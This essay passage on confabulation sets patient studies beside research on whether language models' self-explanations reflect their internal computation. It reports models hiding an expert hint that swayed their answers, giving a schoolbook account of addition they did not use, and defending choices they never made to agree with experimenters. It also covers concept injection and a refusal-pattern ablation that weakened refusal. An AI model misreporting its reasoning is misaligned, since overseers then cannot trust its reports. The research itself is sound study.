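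A better example for Hirstein's argument is a split-brain patient who holds a key in his left hand with his eyes closed. Asked what it is, he confidently names something else, such as a pen or a lighter, when he could easily and accurately have said "I don't know." But patients in the classic tests readily said they had seen nothing on the left, and Hirstein doesn't report how often patients guess rather than admit they don't know.

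### A stage too many?

In his review of *Brain Fiction*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that Hirstein's theory has one stage too many. He takes Hirstein to mean that the process that generates explanations is faulty, as well as the one that checks them. Langdon's review of the book, *Confabulation and delusion*, similarly describes the first error as one that disrupts explanation-making. Levy objects that many confabulations are so ordinary that someone who didn't know the speaker had spent six months in hospital would believe them. Perhaps every brain constantly produces wild ideas and discards them, in which case a faulty check would be enough to cause confabulation.

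This objection is weaker against the version in Hirstein's 2009 chapter, where the first fault lies in memory or perception, because a normal generator working from bad memories will produce ordinary-sounding falsehoods. The two views also lead to different predictions about a patient with good memory and perception but a broken check. If Levy's suggestion is right, she should make strange claims on any subject. On Hirstein's view, she should be mostly accurate and only fail to catch the occasional invented memory of the sort everyone has.

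Levy doesn't think a one-stage theory would explain all the disorders either, because he considers them too different. Korsakoff and split-brain patients may be explaining things normally but without crucial information, while other confabulations need an abnormal mechanism that nobody yet understands.

He is probably right about split-brain patients. He is less convincing about Korsakoff syndrome, where he suggests that patients miss the inconsistencies in their stories because they can't remember them for long enough. The patients with hippocampal damage also forget, but they don't confabulate. And HW, whose memory was also poor, laughed at the idea of having four children after four months of marriage but went on believing it, so noticing the contradiction wasn't enough to correct his belief.

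### Where an idea comes from and why it stays

Psychologists reached a similar theory by studying delusions. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them. Healthy people have a stronger involuntary bodily response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, a review, explains that people with the Capgras delusion lack this difference. A wife's face looks right but doesn't feel right, and the belief that she is an impostor would explain why.

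The impostor idea is a very poor explanation of the odd feeling, though, and anyone who considered the evidence ought to give it up. Two-factor theories therefore propose separate causes for the idea and for the failure to reject it. The odd feeling explains why the person thinks of impostors rather than, say, poisoned food, while some further fault explains why the thought becomes a lasting belief.

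Turner and Coltheart (2010), in a paper also called *Confabulation and delusion*, extend this to confabulation. False memories and delusions may begin in different systems, but patients hold both with conviction, resist counter-evidence, sometimes act on them and often seem unconcerned. Turner and Coltheart think one kind of monitoring fault may cause these shared features. They divide monitoring into an unconscious process that tags suspicious ideas and conscious processes that then examine the tagged ideas.

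The division helps to sort the patients. C gave 1976 as the date without seeming to find it odd, which suggests a missing tag. The early brain signal that Schnider links to out-of-date memories could be something like this tag. HW's laugh suggests that he had the tag but his conscious examination failed. Neither fault is needed to explain P.S.'s answer, because the idea of using a shovel for a chicken shed isn't suspicious.

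If there is only one monitor, however, a patient who has lost it should be wrong about many things. Most patients are wrong about only a few, like the stroke patients who knew about their weakness but not their neglect. C confabulated about his own life, but he confabulated no more than healthy people about general knowledge. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* also notes that confabulating patients can often reason perfectly well about other subjects.

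Hirstein thinks people may have a set of monitoring abilities, each covering part of what they know, although he allows that there might be general processes that are applied to everything but work only on some of it. A set of monitors would explain why each patient goes wrong on one subject. It would also mean that "monitoring has failed" could describe several separate failures, just as "the engine won't start" can describe a flat battery or an empty tank.

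One clinical trial suggests that the failures might have something in common, at least within memory. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that all patients improved, whatever had caused their confabulations, but only after treatment began. They remembered more accurately and could better tell whether information came from the therapist or from themselves. The trial was small and compared treatment with a waiting list, so some of the benefit could have come from the attention patients received. It also doesn't show whether a similar treatment would help someone who denies that his arm is paralysed.

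### The pull to answer

None of these theories explains why patients answer at all when they could say "I don't know". In *Confabulation and conversation*, Coltheart (2017) argues that healthy people also confabulate, and that brain damage need not impair any process to cause confabulation. On this account, the damage produces an abnormal experience, and the patient responds as people generally do, because of what psychologists call "the drive for causal understanding". Coltheart also suggests that people in ordinary conversation are under pressure to answer a question rather than admit ignorance.

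His drive is much like Gazzaniga's interpreter, except that he doesn't assign it a place in the brain. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with his earlier paper with Turner, which attributed confabulation to a fault in monitoring. Both accounts could be right if the drive explains why a patient offers a reason and the fault explains why the patient won't withdraw it.

A drive to explain also doesn't account for every confabulation. "It is December 1976", for example, doesn't give the cause of anything. In *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, which discusses people with dementia, Stammers (2018) describes a rival view that clinical confabulations are stories with a social purpose, not attempts to find causes. The patient who took a painting of the sea as the cue for a long story about his life as a sailor might be an example.

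There is decent evidence for conversational pressure in healthy people. Hirstein mentions that experimenters can create false memory reports by prodding a person to say something after she has admitted that she doesn't remember. But some questions create more pressure than others. Most of Schnider's patients were content not to know who Princess Lolita was. Nobody expects a stranger to know that, but people are expected to know why they did something, and it is embarrassing not to. An experimenter could test the effect of this pressure on split-brain patients by telling them before the card test that "I don't know" is a good reply and that many people give it.

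Conversation can't be the main cause of the other two conditions. Nobody asked the woman with the suitcase to pack it, and Ramachandran's patients were not making conversation when they chose to tie a bow for the bigger box of candy, a choice that lost them the candy.

Bortolotti asks instead what good confabulating might do, focusing mainly on everyday explanations of attitudes and choices. She counts it as a drawback that people who give a badly grounded reason often form further badly grounded beliefs from it. But they usually can't find out the real cause, so the alternative to a false explanation is usually no explanation. Compared with that, a false explanation can help them see themselves as competent and coherent.

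That describes P.S. well, since he could not have found out about the snow scene by thinking harder. It is much less true of someone who denies a paralysis and may fall when he tries to walk. Even where the benefit is real, we can't infer the mechanism from it, because an interpreter or general reasoning could produce an equally pleasant sense of coherence.

### Two deficits from one network

Suppose one patient could explain everything except her own behaviour, and another had the reverse problem. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) gives a reason for caution about taking this as strong evidence for two systems, as neuropsychologists normally would.

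Plaut started from two patients with reading disorders. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. It looks as if the brain handled the two kinds of word separately.

Plaut used an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network learned 40 words, going from spelling to meaning and from meaning to sound, and no part of it was reserved for abstract or concrete words. A group of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the correct meaning. When Plaut cut connections leading in from the letters, the network mostly lost abstract words, and when he cut those leading to the clean-up units, it mostly lost concrete ones.

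This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning in the network than abstract words. The clean-up units could use those extra features, so concrete words relied more on these units and could still be read when the signal from the letters was poor. Abstract words relied more on that signal. This difference between the words produced two opposite deficits.

Bullinaria thinks this is largely an argument about the meaning of "module". Plaut damaged two different places, each of which mattered more for one kind of word, and one could call those places modules.

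Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) partly answer that in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. They built a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units, trained ten versions of it on 80 words, and made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. Then they randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections from letters to meanings. Most of the simulated patients became worse with abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse with concrete words, so the same kind of damage in the same place produced both deficits.

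Bullinaria raises another objection, which may apply to Malharin and colleagues' network because it has only 164 units, whereas a brain has billions of neurons. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module, and he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew.

The lesson about selecting patients holds however that dispute is resolved. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve. If damage varies at random, a few patients will happen to be much worse at one task and a few at the other, and those are the cases that get published. Plaut raises a similar worry about studies of single patients. It also applies to split-brain research, where much of the theory is based on a handful of people and one memorable answer.

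Davies sensibly argues in *Double Dissociation* that a double dissociation never proved there were two modules, because scientific evidence doesn't prove theories in that way. Separate modules remain one possible explanation among several, and artificial networks have added to the alternatives. Knowing where the damage is can help to decide between them. If several patients who couldn't explain themselves all had damage in one place, and those with the opposite problem all had it in another, the contrast would be unlikely to come from a chance pair of extreme cases.

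### The patients nobody has described

Neither Gazzaniga nor Hirstein describes a patient who acts and reasons normally but has lost only the ability to explain her own actions, or one who reasons badly about everything else but explains himself accurately. The cases they do describe are evidence for a difference between having information and checking a belief against it, and have little to do with explaining. People with hippocampal damage can lose information and still know that it is gone, while many of the people in Adair's experiment received the information and did not accept it. The two groups had different problems, though, one with memory and the other with the body.

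The absence of patients who have lost the interpreter is only slight evidence against Gazzaniga's view, because researchers who study confabulation look for people who say false things. Someone without an interpreter would presumably say "I don't know" when asked why she had put the kettle on, and a doctor might mistake this for depression, poor memory or reluctance to answer.

To find a patient who can explain other people's actions but not her own, a researcher would have to ask stroke patients why they had just done something, and then why a stranger in a film had done the same thing. Most would manage both or neither. A patient who could explain only the stranger's action, despite remembering her own and what led up to it, would deserve much closer study. The researcher could then film her hands making tea, without showing her face, and ask why that person had filled the kettle, to see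 whether she could explain her own action when she took it for someone else's.

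## Do a language model's explanations follow the computation behind its answers?

Researchers who ask a patient why he did something can rarely observe what caused the action. They have a better chance with a language model because they can record its activations, ask the same question with one sentence changed, and edit the activations to see what difference that makes.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can help produce the answer. A user can also ask for an explanation afterwards, which can't have influenced the answer. This kind of self-explanation is closer to P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed, because the experimenters asked him to explain his choice only after his hand had moved.

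### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. It contained 30 million "features", many of which switch on for one recognisable idea, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers then mapped which features led to the model's output. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

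1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, for a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the first path can be off by up to four and the model will still get the right answer.

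The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process, in which training favoured whatever produced the right number.

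The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate and adds a step, carrying the 1, that the researchers did not find. Many people would also answer "How did you get that?" by showing how to do the sum.

This is one example, and the researchers picked it because their method worked on it. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The test for disconnection also requires making the model reach 95 in some other way and asking it again to explain, which they did not do. The model would probably give the same schoolbook explanation, but the addition case alone shows only that the explanation was inaccurate.

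### An expert's opinion that explanations leave out

A researcher can also put a cause of the answer in the prompt instead of searching for one inside the model. Miles Turpin and others did this in 2023 and found that when models reason in writing before answering, they can leave out a hint that influenced the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used the same method to study explanations written after the answer.

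Eftekharizadeh asked models each of 2,116 difficult multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. Without the sentence, the models chose that option about 22% of the time. With it, three of the models chose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In those three models, the sentence therefore accounted for roughly three out of every four times they gave the expert's answer.

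Eftekharizadeh then showed the model the question, the expert's sentence and the answer X, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and let it write up to 48 tokens. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option (percentage points) | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
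| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% |

Even the 6.43% figure overstates how often Qwen3-8B acknowledged the expert's influence. The model mentioned the expert in 3.1% of its explanations when it had followed the expert's advice and in 16.7% when it had not. In the second group, the prompt asked the model to justify an answer it had not given, and the model sometimes disagreed with the expert in its explanation.

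Eftekharizadeh checked the counts by reading every explanation flagged by a program and searching the rest for missed mentions. The search found 8 in 8,464 explanations, and 7 of those 8 had hit the 48-token limit. The limit might have hidden other mentions if the model gave its reasons about the subject first and ran out of room before mentioning the expert. The word "Because" may also have prompted the model to argue for X rather than report what had led it to X.

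These models had an advantage over P.S. They could have mentioned the expert's sentence without any access to their own earlier processing, because it was in the prompt. Anyone who read the prompt and the answer would probably have suspected that the expert had influenced it. Like the shoppers who could see how the stockings were arranged, the models didn't mention an influence that was visible to them, although an expert's opinion is a much more obvious influence than a position on a table.

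### Does the explanation use the opinion without naming it?

An explanation can depend on a cause it doesn't mention. V.P. could not describe the frightening film, but it still seems to have affected what she said about the room. To check for something similar in a model, Eftekharizadeh looked at the probabilities it gave each possible first word after "Because". Changing which wrong option the expert recommended shifted these probabilities a little. Eftekharizadeh used that shift as the unit, so a score of 1 means editing the activations had as much effect as rewriting the expert's sentence.

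In one test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a small group of network components that carried the expert's influence into the explanation. The most important components carried 1.85 times as much of it as similar components chosen at random, below the factor of two required in advance.

Another test copied activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage and found no clear evidence that the explanation uses information from the answer. The copied activations shifted the first word by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had recommended a different option shifted it by 0.189. Most of the effect therefore came from inserting foreign activations, whatever they contained. After Eftekharizadeh corrected a misalignment in the copying, the difference between the two shifts was indistinguishable from zero.

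The most thorough test began by finding where the model recorded the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh calculated how the model's activations changed together when the expert recommended one option instead of another. Such a pattern of change is called a "direction". On questions not used in this calculation, the directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the three main models, so the activations contained a record of the choice. If the explanation uses that record, erasing it should change the explanation.

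In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction shifted the first word by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the sentence. The shift was small but statistically clear, and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. Many researchers would have reported, without further tests, that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control. For each question used to calculate the directions, the labels for which options the expert had recommended were randomly reassigned, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same. The resulting direction contained no reliable information about the expert's choice, but erasing it still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that this share had to be clearly below half. The two edits were about the same size, so the control's effect can't be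 explained by a larger edit.

Among the other models, Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and Qwen3-8B showed an effect of about 0.01%, which also failed the control. Llama-3.2-1B passed in a version of the test that replaced the record of the expert's choice instead of erasing it. But the real edit in that version was about three times as large as the placebo edit and twelve times as large as the random one, so its size may explain its larger effect.

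Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanation's access to the cause is "not established", but doesn't claim that it is absent. The test changed one direction at one point in the text, in an early layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. The explanation might depend on the information in a later layer or in a more complicated form. It might also depend on the expert's sentence, which the edit left unchanged in the prompt. Changing the expert's recommendation also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a clear success would have been hard to interpret.

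I

### Asking newer models what they relied on

Models with a few billion parameters are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones might explain themselves better. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models, meaning the most capable available. A user asked a trivia question and suggested an answer, and the model had to end its reply with a line naming anything it had relied on.

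The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer but gave it at most once in four attempts without the suggestion. Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of those that had made no difference.

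Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of error into one score by averaging the share of influential suggestions a model credited and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. A model that guessed would score 0.50. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, and GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, which no frontier model exceeded.

The researchers then trained four smaller open models on their own replies, after correcting the last line to match what had influenced each answer. Scores rose from a range of 0.49 to 0.80 to a range of 0.85 to 0.90. But an onlooker could score nearly as well by assuming that a suggestion mattered whenever the model agreed with it. A fairer test uses only the replies in which the model agreed. On those, three of the trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before training.

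The training taught the models something that agreement alone doesn't reveal, possibly how to judge which questions they would have got right unaided. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. The skill also carried over unevenly. A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting other sources, such as a search tool's output.

The score in this experiment also depended on which text the researchers examined. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it scored 0.74 for that reasoning but only 0.50 for its final line. A model can therefore mention a cause in its written reasoning and still leave it out of what it tells the user.

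A model's fluent explanation of a mistake is not reliable evidence of how it made the mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six frontier models that tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their errors after learning the correct answers. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it was also the least accurate and most confident when identifying the writing. With only six models, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to mistake a good diagnosis for self-knowledge.

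### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Johansson and colleagues handed people a photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this trick to the work of people whom AI companies pay to compare two model responses and pick the better one. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs. After four of those judgments, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that identified it as their selection, and they were asked for their reasons.

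People did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, close to the 87% missed at the time in Johansson's study of swapped faces. One person chose a response that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Other people gave reasons that fitted only the response they had chosen, as some of Johansson's volunteers did. The 91% probably overstates how completely people were fooled, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said so, and 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness during the study or in a questionnaire afterwards.

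Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice, and the experimenter replied as if it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the switch in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The comparison with people is unfair because the models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the people could no longer see theirs.

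In another version, the models gave only a letter for their first choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu takes this as a sign that such models catch the error by comparing the claim with their earlier text. That seems right for those four, but six models still caught the error almost every time with only the letter, and one accepted the false claim less often than before.

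A model may also go along with a false claim without believing it, and defend a choice it never made even though the correct letter is in its context. In a third version, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. About half of the thirteen models in this comparison switched in more than 91% of trials, which suggests that some of them may defend the false choice only to agree with the experimenter.

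Removing the letter as well would not show whether a model has an internal record of its choice. In the usual design, removing text also removes its activations, which is where any such record would be. To separate the effect of the record, if there is one, from the effect of the text, researchers have to change the activations and leave the text alone.

### When self-explanations help

An explanation that poorly describes how a model reached one answer can still help predict its answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer about a patient who differed in one or two details, first without seeing the explanation and then with it.

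The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and it was positive for every model, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The result applies to explanations given before the answer as well as after it, because Mayne and colleagues tested both.

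This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave. But a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, the same standard Nisbett and Wilson applied to people. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
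|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations won in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. An outsider's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge. Part of it might come from models seeing their own written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had an advantage. A model's general tendencies could also explain the difference. A model that generally treats age as important in heart disease will tend to mention age when it explains a diagnosis and to change its diagnosis when the age changes. Its explanation could match its behaviour without drawing on the computation behind that particular answer. The doctors who recognised their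 own prescribing habits ten months later may have had this kind of general knowledge about themselves.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Its answers may vary from run to run, but the principle it gave fits only the first choice. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

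*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model tries to edit a text so that its own answer changes. The edits worked more often for larger models, with a rise of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among commercial models, so the trend may level off. The larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so these models may have become better at predicting what would change anyone's answer. That is little help when a model has a quirk of its own, such as swerving only when the pedestrians in its path are women.

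## Can language models read any of their own internal states?

An explanatory system fully disconnected from the rest of the model would have to explain an earlier answer from the text alone, as an outsider would. The expert-hint study found no clear sign that small models do better than an outsider could, but a model that fails to use one internal record might still be able to read others.

Other researchers have tried the reverse. They add something to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Some large models sometimes do.

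### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026) calls this method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, first published these experiments in October 2025.

To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he asks a model "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. He then subtracts the average activations he gets when he asks about other words:

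pattern for "bread" = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for other words

The remaining pattern is roughly what is special to bread. He multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations in one layer during a new conversation in which nobody mentions bread.

In that conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lindsey counts a reply as a success only if it makes sense, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something was pushing it towards bread.

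Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with an injected thought, and it never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is too low for chance to explain the gap. But the 20% comes from the best layer and injection strength Lindsey tried.

When the injection was weak, the model usually said that it detected nothing. When it was too strong, the model rambled about the concept or wrote nonsense. At strengths in between, the injected word could affect the model's reply even when the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." V.P., the split-brain patient who saw a frightening film, may have been in a similar position when she talked about red trees but couldn't say what she had seen.

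When a model correctly reports an injected word, naming the word is less impressive than saying that there was an injection. A strong push towards "bread" makes a model likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. But the pattern for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so something else has to explain why the model says it detected one.

Lindsey checked whether the injection makes models say yes to everything by asking unrelated questions to which the answer is clearly no. Injecting the same patterns did not produce more yeses. He also checked whether the model says yes because this gives it an opening to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. He told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

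However, the ability depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injections, the model said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one. But only two of its 50 replies suggested that it had picked up the planted concept.

Even the successful replies contain claims that nobody can check, such as a thought feeling intrusive or being like a light coming on in a dark room. Lindsey thinks these details may be confabulations, since the experiment can only confirm that a concept was injected and which one it was.

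### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured these separately, repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

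| Rate, from the worst layer to the best | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Both models detected injections much more often than they identified them correctly. These percentages leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often caused, so they overstate how often an injection led to a correct report.

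Lederman and Mahowald found no relationship in meaning between the models' wrong guesses and the planted concepts. If the models could partly detect a concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives it a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, pleasant words for things people can see or touch.

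Three further experiments point the same way:

- **A hint.** The researchers made the model say the concept aloud earlier in the conversation, for example by making it reply "Bread." to the instructions. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but noticing by only up to 11.4.
- **Stopping early.** They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen noticed injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
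- **Timing.** "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct answers came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. The models then guess what it is, and are right mainly when the injection keeps pushing them towards the correct word. The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal prompts a made-up account of its content. This also resembles Gazzaniga's interpretation of V.P.'s fear.

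This may apply to Claude too, since Lindsey also kept the injection going while the model replied. When he injected random patterns, which have no meaning, Opus 4.1 also reported a thought, but in only 9 of 100 trials and at a much higher strength.

Researchers disagree about whether the signal has content. Pearson-Vogel and others injected a concept only early in a conversation and found that the model later still held information distinguishing it from other concepts on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may persist without the model being able to recognise it as an injected thought. The reply is fair, but it makes their own claim harder to refute, because almost any lingering trace could count as information the model doesn't recognise.

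Their controls also show that some of the apparent detection is not real. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

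### How a model notices

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that do the noticing. Lindsey is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check of his work, unlike Lederman and Mahowald's. The team mostly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and broke its activity into features, as the addition study had done with Claude.

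The proposed process has two stages. Features called gates are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates a large number of earlier features, many of which respond to particular kinds of concept. Together these features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their levels without an injection. The rate at which the model detected injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers had already written "Yes" for the model, the rate at which it named the concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing an injected concept and naming it are largely separate.

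Models may also detect some injections even when they give their default answer of "No." In trials where their models denied any injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Later layers brought the odds back down, so the signal did not reach the reply.

Some of this denial appears to come from training. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse certain requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern that produces Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

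Training also seems to create the ability. Before its conversational training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The researchers traced the change in OLMo, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. OLMo could first tell when a thought had been injected after it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies, which had nothing to do with injected thoughts. Nobody knows what purpose the ability normally serves, since a model never encounters an injection in ordinary use. Lindsey suggests that it may be a by-product of a general way of detecting unusual activity.

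### Training models to report on themselves

Training might teach a model to report its own states if it already holds information about them. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single pattern, which they added to the model's activations throughout a conversation. On 100 new concepts, the pattern raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. Because the training changed so little in the model, it probably strengthened an ability the model already had.

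They also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models more extensively to report injections. The best result was 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on concepts that weren't in the training data, again without false alarms. So models can at least learn to name what researchers put into them. The training also made the models worse at refusing harmful requests, which fits Macar and colleagues' finding that stronger refusal goes with weaker self-report.

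Injected concepts are artificial, though. To explain a decision, a model has to report something that influenced that decision. Lindsey describes a closer test of this, in which Plunkett and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights that set how much each feature of an option counted. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

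Asking the models about their weights is like asking a doctor how much weight he gives blood pressure. But the models' weights were random, so nobody could guess them from common knowledge. To report them, the models must have been using something training had left inside them.

But the weights were lasting features of the models, like a person's habits, so a model could report them without reading the state behind any particular choice. Binder and others' work on self-prediction raises the same issue. According to Lindsey, they trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and others argue that we should expect this if models predict similar models best, since every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that a model has an advantage in predicting itself but doesn't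 think these results show that it is aware of its own processing.

Lederman and Mahowald also cite Li and others, who trained models to explain their own computations. Such training can show that a model contains information about its computations and that later steps can use it, but not what the model's explanations depended on before the training.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's forced-word test is closer to the split-brain experiments, because it asks the model about something it appears to have done. It relies on the fact that users can often write part of a model's reply for it. The test goes like this:

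1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks it to say the first word that comes to mind.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, the experimenter fills in a random word as its reply, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

Models usually say, correctly, that it was an accident. No split-brain patient gave this answer in the cases Gazzaniga and LeDoux recount.

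A model could get this right in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge that "bread" is an unlikely response to it, as any outsider could. Or it could check the word against a record of what it had been about to say, stored in its earlier activations.

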